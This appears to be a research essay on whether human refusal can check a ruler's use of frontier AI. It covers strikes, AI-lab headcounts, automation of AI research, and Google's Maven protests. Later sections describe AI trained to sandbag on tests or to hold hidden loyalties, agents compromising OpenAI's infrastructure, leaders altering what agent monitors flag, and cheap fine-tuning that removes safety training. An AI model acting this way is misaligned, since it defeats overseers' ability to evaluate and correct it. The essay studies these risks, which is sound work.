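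The controllers had few allies. Airline pilots kept flying. If they had refused, the FAA's substitute controllers would have had no planes to direct. Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights for about two days, which disrupted traffic across the Atlantic, and then went back to work. In October the union lost its legal right to represent the controllers.

Replacing them was still slow and expensive. The FAA needed years to train a full new workforce, and in the meantime supervisors and the remaining controllers worked long hours. Reagan could accept this because he needed only a service that passengers would tolerate.

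The controllers wanted better pay from Reagan, an elected president, and most of the public took his side. They were not trying to remove him or stop him abusing his power. Their defeat is therefore weak evidence of how pilots or passengers would react to a strike against a dictator. It is better evidence about whether skilled workers can be replaced, since the government managed without most of a highly skilled workforce it had spent years training.

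### Belarus, 2020

In 2020, workers in Belarus went on strike amid mass protests, which the American controllers did not have. On 9 August the authorities announced that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won about 80 per cent of the vote. Huge crowds protested against the result, and police detained nearly 7,000 people within days. Workers then walked out at some of the largest state companies, including the Minsk Tractor Works, the truck maker BelAZ and Belaruskali, a potash producer that earned the country much of its foreign currency. When Lukashenko visited a Minsk vehicle factory on 17 August, workers shouted at him to leave.

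The strikes frightened the government but seldom closed a whole plant. Many people joined a meeting or missed a shift and then went back to work, which makes it hard to count the strikers. Managers threatened to fire strikers, and police arrested their leaders. When state television staff walked out, Russian specialists replaced them. Russia also promised to send police if Lukashenko needed them, and agreed to lend Belarus $1.5 billion.

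The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya called a national strike for 26 October. Students, small businesses and some factory workers took part, but most big state enterprises kept running. The police and army stayed loyal, and Lukashenko remained in power.

IT workers were prominent in the protests. Tens of thousands of people worked for companies in the Hi-Tech Park, a programme that gave software firms tax breaks. Before the election, programmers helped build Golos, an online platform where voters could submit photographs of their ballots, and its data provided evidence that officials had falsified the count. After the violence began, more than 2,000 people in the industry signed an open letter calling for new elections and warning that technology companies might leave.

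Mikita Mikado, a founder of the software company PandaDoc, offered financial help to police officers who resigned. Police raided the company's Minsk office in September and arrested four employees. Many IT workers and some companies moved abroad over the following years.

Their skills helped the opposition, but a strike by them would have done little to stop Lukashenko. Most of the large software firms sold to foreign customers, so a programmer who stopped work might delay an American company's product without affecting the police in Minsk. The IT workers had the marketplace power that Silver describes, since other countries wanted to hire them, but they had very little power over the work that kept Lukashenko in office. When they emigrated, he lost tax revenue but also critics.

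### Replacement, duration and allies

In all these disputes except the one in Berlin, the government got at least part of the work going again, sometimes without new people. The Shah's army forced the original strikers back to work in November 1978. The FAA used supervisors, and Lukashenko borrowed television staff from a friendly country. A count of engineers looking for work would therefore understate how many could do a particular job, because it would leave out managers who used to do the job, retired staff, military specialists and people an allied government could lend.

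The quality of the replacements matters less if the ruler can accept worse service. Reagan could cancel flights for months, but Kapp could not run a government for a week without money from the state bank. The few officials who could sign for that money were probably harder to replace than most of the 12 million strikers.

Time did not always favour the government. Kapp fell so quickly that the strikers did not go long without wages, and in Iran the state kept paying many of the strikers. The Shah's government also had to find fuel every day during a cold winter. But a government with savings, foreign loans or a stockpile can wait, as Britain did with its coal, and a finished AI model is also a kind of stockpile.

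Kapp and the Shah lost the support of their soldiers before they fell, while Lukashenko kept his. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and strikes that failed quietly are less likely to be remembered. Still, it would be risky for engineers to assume they could win against a government whose police and army remained loyal. The strikers in Iran came closest to winning without soldiers' help, because they controlled the army's fuel. Engineers would have similar power only over an army that could not operate without the systems they run.

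## How many people it takes to build and run frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), together employ roughly 10,000 people, far fewer than went on strike in Iran's oil industry. Many of these employees do not build or run models, and a ruler could manage without them.

### The laboratories

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the same filing that the staff had grown more than fivefold since December 2024, which means it had at most about 1,060 people then. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026)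 gives roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025, so at least 3,000 or so of the 5,300 had joined in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* notes that information about the plan came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, still put the number at roughly 4,500.

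Staff at the other laboratories are harder to count. Google doesn't publish a headcount for DeepMind, but press estimates in 2025 were around 6,000. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, which makes its staff harder to count separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose models came close to the American ones at the start of 2025, had fewer than 200 people, according to press reports at the time.

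These totals include people whose refusal a ruler might hardly notice. At Anthropic, technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of staff over about a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If the share was still 56 per cent in September, about 3,000 of the 5,300 employees were technical. OpenAI's planned hires included salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its products. If they all left, the company would lose customers, but a government that pays for AI out of taxes does not need many.

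The totals also leave out people who work for suppliers and contractors. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, so many of the technicians who keep its models running work for other companies. Whether data workers are counted depends on who employs them. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off at least 500 of about 1,500 people who prepared training data. A laboratory that bought the same work from a contractor would have had a much smaller headcount.

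OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched ChatGPT that November. So a few hundred people had built what was then the most capable model and were also running a service with millions of users. They had help from Microsoft's data centers and outside data workers, and today's systems are larger and more complicated, so 375 is not a safe estimate for 2026. Still, the figure suggests that most of the people OpenAI has hired since are there to do more things, or to do them faster.

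### The people named on a model

Technical reports usually list contributors, so they give a rough idea of how many people work on one model. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 credited roughly 280 people. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000.

Companies have different rules about whom to list as contributors, so Gemini did not necessarily need ten times as many people as GPT-4. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models is more useful because it groups contributors by how long they worked on the project. It lists roughly 200 core contributors, who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and more than 300 others, who worked on it for at least a fifth.

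DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including some who had already left. About three-quarters worked in research and engineering, and the rest labelled data or handled business and legal matters. DeepSeek had learned a lot from other laboratories' published work, but it also invented ways to train a large model with fewer chips. A team that can keep close to the frontier therefore plausibly needs at least about 150 technical people.

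Copying a known design takes far fewer people. In 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3 and meant to perform about as well. The paper had 19 authors, who trained the model on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. A small team can evidently do this, but it has to watch the training run closely. A frontier model in 2026 takes many times more chips, so a team copying one would need more people or better software for recovering from faults.

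### Data centers and chip companies

Data centers need far more people to build them than to run them.

| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, as planned in early 2025 | about 1,500 | about 100 |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft | about 3,000 at the peak | about 500, rising to 800 with a second data center |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta | about 5,000 at the peak | at least 500 |

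The Wall Street Journal reported the Abilene figures, and the others come from announcements by Microsoft and the state of Louisiana. The figures are forecasts, and companies that want local support have a reason to promise plenty of jobs. The Abilene site has also grown since the report. Still, construction crews outnumber the permanent staff several times. The crews could delay a new data center by refusing to build it, but they couldn't shut down a finished one by refusing to work.

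Even a site with 500 permanent staff has far fewer people in the building at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for illness and holidays. If a site has 100 people on shifts, about 20 are at work on an average night.

The chip companies are much bigger. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training and running AI models, reported about 36,000 employees in January 2025, three-quarters of them in research and development. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, had more than 83,000 at the end of 2024. The Dutch company ASML had more than 44,000. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns on those chips.

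Supplying one government with AI chips would not require most of these people. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, and many of Nvidia's engineers are designing future products. In 2024 TSMC planned to employ about 6,000 people at three fabs in Arizona, or about 2,000 at each. But one fab with a loyal staff would not be enough, because a finished AI chip also needs memory from another manufacturer and a factory that packages the parts together, and ASML's engineers help keep the printing machines working.

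### Four tasks

Whether a group can veto a ruler's plans depends on which task the ruler needs done. The table gives rough estimates for four tasks. None of the companies publishes such figures. The third column assumes that the right specialists are among those who stay and that everyone else leaves, including suppliers. It also assumes that the ruler accepts slower or less reliable work, keeps the software and AI tools the staff already use, and still has electricity, water and police.

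| Task | Minimum crew | How long that crew could continue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the next frontier model | 150 to 1,000 researchers and engineers | perhaps one or two years before it fell well behind rivals |
| Training a known design | 20 to 100 engineers, plus a data-center crew | one training run, lasting two to four months |
| Running a finished model at one site | 60 to 180 people, including technicians and guards | one to three years, with fewer working chips each year |
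| Replacing worn-out chips | 5,000 to 20,000 people in several countries | weeks or months, until chemicals and spare parts ran out |

The lower figure for inventing a model is about the size of DeepSeek's technical team. The upper figure is about five times the number of core contributors to Llama 3, because newer models involve more kinds of work and larger computer systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, even though AI agents now do much of the coding.

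Checking what those agents produce also takes people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that staff directed worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The paper concludes that human attention now limits how much the company can use its agents. A ruler who cared less about mistakes could do less checking, and so might need fewer people than a company that has to keep its customers.

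The estimate of how many people it takes to train a known design starts from the OPT paper's 19 authors and allows for a much larger system. A team that only repeats what others have worked out cannot keep up with rivals by itself. But a ruler may be satisfied with an old design trained on new data, such as a country's police files.

The estimate for running a model is based on 10 to 30 posts staffed around the clock, covering repairs, electrical equipment, cooling, the network and the gates. Staffing them takes 50 to 150 people, and another 10 to 30 engineers look after the software and its security. Twitter is a useful comparison for the software side, although it was not running a frontier model. After Musk bought the company in October 2022, he cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 in less than six months. The site had more faults but stayed online, so most of the people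 who left were evidently not needed to keep it running in the short term.

The chip estimate is the least certain. It includes one or two fabs of about 2,000 people each, plus the memory, packaging and service work they depend on, and nobody has tried to run a supply chain that small.

### Who can change, copy or stop a model

In any of these crews, a few people may have much more control over the model than the rest. The people with the legal right to decide what happens to a model are not always the ones able to carry out that decision.

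Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Mint. The share gives them great influence over the company but does not give them access to its servers. If they ordered a release and the engineers who controlled the files refused, they would have to find someone else with access. An engineer may also be able to copy a model without having any right to do so.

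A few people can sometimes change how a model behaves. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. xAI said someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing a model's weights is harder to do unnoticed, because it takes computing time and more skill than editing those instructions, which can be done in minutes.

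Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can release them, so keeping the model from a ruler requires everyone with a copy to refuse. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023. Within about a week somebody had put them on the open internet, and no later refusal could undo that.

One person may also be able to shut a service down, but keeping it down is harder. On his last day at work in November 2017, a contractor at Twitter deactivated President Donald Trump's account, which was restored 11 minutes later. If an AI engineer switched off a model, colleagues could likewise restart it if they were willing and had the files.

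Companies that protect their models from spies also make it harder for one employee to act alone. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security, partly by requiring more than one person to authorise access to its models' weights. Such a rule can stop an engineer from stealing a model for a ruler, but it can also stop an engineer from deleting one that a ruler is misusing. If only a handful of people can give approval, each person's refusal matters more, though whoever administers the system may be able to appoint others.

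Few companies say how many people do this security work. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its next security standard would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, including people in related jobs. At its size in September 2026, that would be 265 to 530 people, most of whom would not have access to the weights. The company has since rewritten the policy, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

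Outside companies also have some control. Anthropic's prospectus lists its dependence on a limited number of cloud providers and suppliers as a risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. A provider that cut off its computers could stop much of Anthropic's service without touching the weights. A ruler who wanted to keep Anthropic's models running would therefore also need these providers' staff to cooperate, or enough computers of his own.

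### A ruler with a finished model

Suppose a ruler already has a trained model and a data center with 10,000 chips, eight to a server. He also has fuel for the backup generators and a supply of spare parts. He wants to use the model to read the messages of 50 million people and pick out possible opponents.

This may not need the whole building. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 it served its users with at most 278 servers of eight chips each. The servers took in 608 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 342 billion were repeated text that the system had already processed and saved. The other 266 billion equal roughly 4,000 English words for every person in a country of 50 million. A larger model would need more chips, but the ruler has 1,250 servers, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used.

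To run an existing AI system tomorrow, a ruler would need one shift of perhaps 10 to 30 people to watch the power and cooling, replace failed parts and guard the site. At least one of them would have to know how to restart the software. He would also need the electricity company, and police willing to make arrests. All of this could continue even if OpenAI lost all its researchers overnight.

Within a month the ruler needs the other shifts and some engineers, about 60 to 180 people in all. Someone has to connect the model to new sources of messages, repair security flaws and find out why it is flagging the wrong people. Suppose the site has a staff of 150 and needs 100 of them to keep going, and the ruler can borrow 60 technicians from the army. By the formula used earlier, more than 73 per cent of the staff would have to refuse before the work stopped. If only five people can restart the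 system after a complete power failure, those five may be able to stop the work by themselves, but only if the power fails or somebody shuts the system down.

Even if nobody repaired the machines, they would not all stop at once. Meta's Llama 3 paper records 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Significant manual intervention was needed only three times, because software handled the rest. If each interruption had permanently disabled an eight-chip server, half the servers would be gone after about six months, and the ruler's 1,250 servers would fall to 278 after about 13 months.

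That rate of loss is probably too high, since many faults disappear after a restart. But the calculation leaves out the most serious failures, such as a broken cooling system or a network fault, which can stop a whole building in minutes. Without anyone to fix those, the ruler's AI might run for a few weeks, or only until the first such failure.

The ruler may not need replacement chips within three years, even if he wants them. Of Meta's 419 interruptions, 220 came from faulty chips or their attached memory. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year, and three-quarters would still be working after three years. As long as technicians kept everything else in order, the ruler would have far more than the 278 servers he needs. The chips would presumably fail more often as they aged, but a refusal at TSMC or ASML could still delay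 his expansion for years before it affected his existing surveillance.

He may also want a better model by then, because people will have learned to write messages the old one misses. If he can use a published design, he needs 20 to 100 engineers to train it. The researchers who invent frontier models have a veto over him only if he has to keep up with another government, or with opponents whose own AI is improving.

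## How far AI can replace the people who build and run it

A ruler may need only 60 to 180 people to keep a finished model running, and 150 to 1,000 to invent a better one. If AI could do their work, he might need almost nobody. AI companies would probably reach that point before governments, because their engineers already hand much of their work to the companies' own models.

### How a leader could replace the staff

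A company could replace its engineers with AI without anyone planning to misuse it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to do the work of senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would make it less productive, so it follows any legal instruction. Secretly making the next model loyal to the head of the company may not break any law, so the system would do that too if instructed.

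The company now needs fewer engineers, and fewer people have a reason to use its most powerful models. Its head can restrict access further on security grounds while keeping full access himself. He can have AI systems alter the next model and train it to deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it. The army might eventually adopt a later model built from it without knowing whom that model obeys.

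In April 2025, Forethought argued that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would very likely notice. Even engineers too frightened to refuse can therefore hinder a leader, because any of them might tell a journalist or a regulator. Replacing them with AI removes these potential witnesses as well as the people who might object.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, applies the same reasoning to heads of state in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A leader who relies on people has to give them a justification they can accept, whereas AI systems might follow his instructions with "far fewer qualms". Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society refused to cooperate. With good enough AI, the officers might have replaced the people who refused.

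This argument holds only if AI does nearly all of the work. A company head who replaced 95 per cent of the engineers would still have to persuade, pay or deceive the other 5 per cent.

### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experiments.

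The share of code lines written by Claude is weak evidence of who was in charge. If an engineer chooses a task and spends an afternoon checking the 1,000 lines Claude writes for it, all 1,000 count as Claude's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

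Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The answer was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint. The measure uses a scale with six levels, of which the top three matter here:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | large parts of a task | direct it closely |
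| AL4, "leads" | most of a task, from a general instruction | supervise |
| AL5 | finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | nothing |

More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Anthropic's models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

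It would help to know how hard the supervisor's job is. If supervisors mostly approve what Claude has done, a ruler could give the job to almost any loyal engineer, but if they regularly catch serious mistakes, he would need people about as good as the ones who left.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

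OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work staff hand to agents, not how many staff the agents could replace. OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions.

AI models are still weak at choosing what to do next, though they are improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent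 of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both tests.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A laboratory without its researchers would also face many questions where agents have no score to improve by trial and error.

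### How much faster the work goes

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an outside estimate three months later, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

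These two statements are compatible, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared one period with another. METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Many of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

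In informal Slack polls, employees themselves reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In June, METR had measured how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but it did not consider those figures robust either.

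METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the conclusion by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

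An AI assistant can still weaken its users' power to stop work by leaving. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days of people's work, and AI now does 80 of those days' work almost instantly. The full staff can finish in a fifth of the time, and if four-fifths of them leave, the rest can finish in the original time, provided that the right specialists stay. The project still stops if everyone leaves, because the remaining 20 days' work needs people.

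By the formula used earlier, if AI cut the minimum crew of a 1,000-person organisation from 400 to 80 and no replacements were available, the share who must refuse would rise from 60 to 92 per cent. But a ruler who has to keep up with rivals needs the organisation to work faster than it did last year, because the rivals' AI is speeding them up too.

Checking is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a few experienced reviewers might be able to delay the work of thousands of agents, unless their employer decides to skip the checks.

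### After the staff have left

All of these figures come from companies whose employees were at work. If those employees walked out, the agents would still need working computers, permission to use them and someone to decide what the agents should do.

AI can already do some of the work of keeping the computers running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two or three days. A company head with the right passwords could presumably have asked Claude to do the same.

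OpenAI's researchers also seem to need their colleagues less. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. If agents can answer most of the questions people brought to these sessions, newcomers can take over unfamiliar systems much more easily than the navy technicians who replaced Iran's oil workers could.

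But a few people can still stop a great deal of automated work. OpenAI shut down its container service on 20 July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The service provides the isolated environments where agents run code during training. OpenAI soon restored it under tighter restrictions, and one kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted. Management supported this shutdown, though, and engineers refusing a leader's orders would not have that support.

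Stopping work on one model may just shift computing power to others. In August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. If engineers refused to work on a ruler's most dangerous model, its chips might likewise be used for other models.

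Few people watch what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. Those people might discover a leader's secret project, but only if the software flagged it, and the leader might be able to change what it flags.

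If all but 100 of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical employees stopped work, AI agents probably could not yet replace the missing researchers well enough for the company to keep up with its rivals. This could change quickly. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

### Repairs and chip factories

Claude can find a faulty setting but cannot replace a broken pump. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has shown a robot that replaces faulty hard drives by itself, but this is one of the easier repairs because hard drives slide out of slots designed for quick replacement. A robot would need far more dexterity to repair Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips, because it has liquid cooling and more than 5,000 copper cables.

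A ruler may not need robots if the servers can run long enough without repair. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed container of servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years. Six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. These were ordinary servers in dry nitrogen, surrounded by cold water, and AI chips run much hotter. Still, a ruler who expected his technicians to refuse could install many spare servers beforehand and leave failed ones unrepaired.

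Chip factories have used robots for decades. In a modern factory, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes. TSMC nevertheless planned to employ about 2,000 people at each of its factories in Arizona. Automation has taken over most of the carrying, but people still maintain the machines and work out why chips are faulty.

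AI might reduce the skill these jobs require before robots can do them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when travel was difficult, ASML's engineers used headsets to guide customers' technicians remotely through work on its machines. An AI system might one day guide a soldier in the same way. The ruler would still need somebody to do the work, but he could choose from many more people, so a skilled technician who refused would be easier to replace.

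Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots still needed significant technical progress to match people at every task. Anthropic expects that robotics might advance quickly once AI can improve itself. Until then, technicians are likely to keep the power to refuse for longer than programmers, particularly where they maintain equipment that must be repaired when it breaks.

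### Could the models refuse instead?

If AI systems do the work of soldiers and engineers, companies could train them to refuse unlawful orders too. Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law. Under these rules, AI systems that work on AI research would also refuse to help anyone hide loyalties in a model or get around a company's security.

Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check, and wants Claude to provide a similar one by refusing to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic itself asks. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

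A model has some advantages over that soldier. Nobody can threaten its family or stop its pay, and one copy's refusal need not depend on whether enough others will join it. But the decisions of 30,000 copies of one model are not independent. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of them, and whoever changes the model changes them all.

A rule for when AI should refuse orders is also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about which orders are lawful. A model that searches messages for terrorists may be unable to detect when the names on its list belong to opposition politicians. Forethought notes that a military leader could use AI to prepare justifications that other AI systems would accept. A model that refused too readily would be less useful, which would give its owner a respectable reason to loosen the rules.

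AI systems that correctly refuse to join a coup may still fail to stop it. Davidson suggests that it might be enough for a plotter if 10 per cent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. The inactive systems would be like army units that stay in barracks during a coup.

The biggest weakness of relying on a model to refuse is that the company can retrain it. Under its constitution, Claude may decline a task but should not resist legitimate efforts by Anthropic to correct, retrain or shut it down. This rule makes sense because a model that could prevent its own correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But it means Claude's refusal protects the public only as long as the people in charge of its training want it to. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not those it has for specialised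 uses.

Anyone else who has a model's weights can retrain it too. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's model on a single chip for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests. Newer models may be harder to change, but a ruler would have much more money. He could not retrain a model this way if he had access to it only through a company's servers, so the company's engineers could still protect the rules by keeping the weights from him.

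Forethought proposes spreading control over the rules. Laws are harder to remove than company policies, and a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, though it may be able to threaten the supplier. Armies could buy AI from several companies and require more than one official to approve dangerous commands. Companies could keep records of how their own staff use AI and let outside auditors examine models for hidden loyalties. All of these measures rely on people who might refuse a leader, including some who do not work for him.

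If such people were gone, a leader who wanted to remove the rules would need an AI system willing to do the retraining. He might already have one, because AI companies give some employees "helpful-only" models, which have few of the safeguards in the versions they sell.

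## Google's employees and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon AI contract. In 2026 they tried to stop it from signing another, but it signed anyway. Both times they relied mainly on petitions, resignations and private lobbying, so comparing the two disputes shows fairly well what those methods depend on.

### Project Maven

The US Defense Department began Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Contractors trained software to flag people, vehicles and buildings in the footage for analysts to check. Google joined as a subcontractor that autumn, supplying engineers and TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems. The company called the work non-offensive because people would review whatever the software flagged. Many employees disagreed because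 the military also used drone footage to choose targets.

Most staff learned of the contract in February 2018, when colleagues discussed it on an internal mailing list. The news site Gizmodo made it public in early March. By April about 3,000 employees, according to Belfield, had signed a protest letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter later had about 4,000 signatures, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees were resigning.

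On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles in which Google promised not to build weapons meant to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. The company said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

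A few engineers went further than signing a letter. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine had refused to build an "air gap" for Google's cloud, which would physically separate it from other networks. Google needed the feature to win secret military work, but managers postponed it. It was not especially difficult to build, so other engineers could take over. Google now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud to governments and armed forces.

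The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Google on Maven. Google's engineers kept working until the contract expired, which gave the Pentagon nine months to make other arrangements, and TensorFlow was free for anyone to use. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a new weapons company, was working on the project. Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over much of it by the end of that year. In 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for a later version, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the military used Maven to select targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

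Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but it didn't stop the project. Other contractors were already working on it, and nobody has published an estimate of any delay. Google's staff could end their employer's part in Maven, but the Pentagon could continue without Google.

### From the walkout to the sit-ins

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Without them, it may have been unable to win the contract anyway.

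Meanwhile, in August, The Intercept revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was building for China. Employees wrote another open letter opposing it, and two of them complained in an email, quoted by Belfield, that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

More than a thousand people signed a letter against Dragonfly, but some of the most effective opposition came from Google's privacy reviewers, a much smaller group that was in a position to hold up the work. According to The Intercept, the project's engineers had been studying searches that people in China made on a website Google owned. The privacy team objected when it found out. Managers then told the engineers to stop using the data, which they needed to develop the search engine. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

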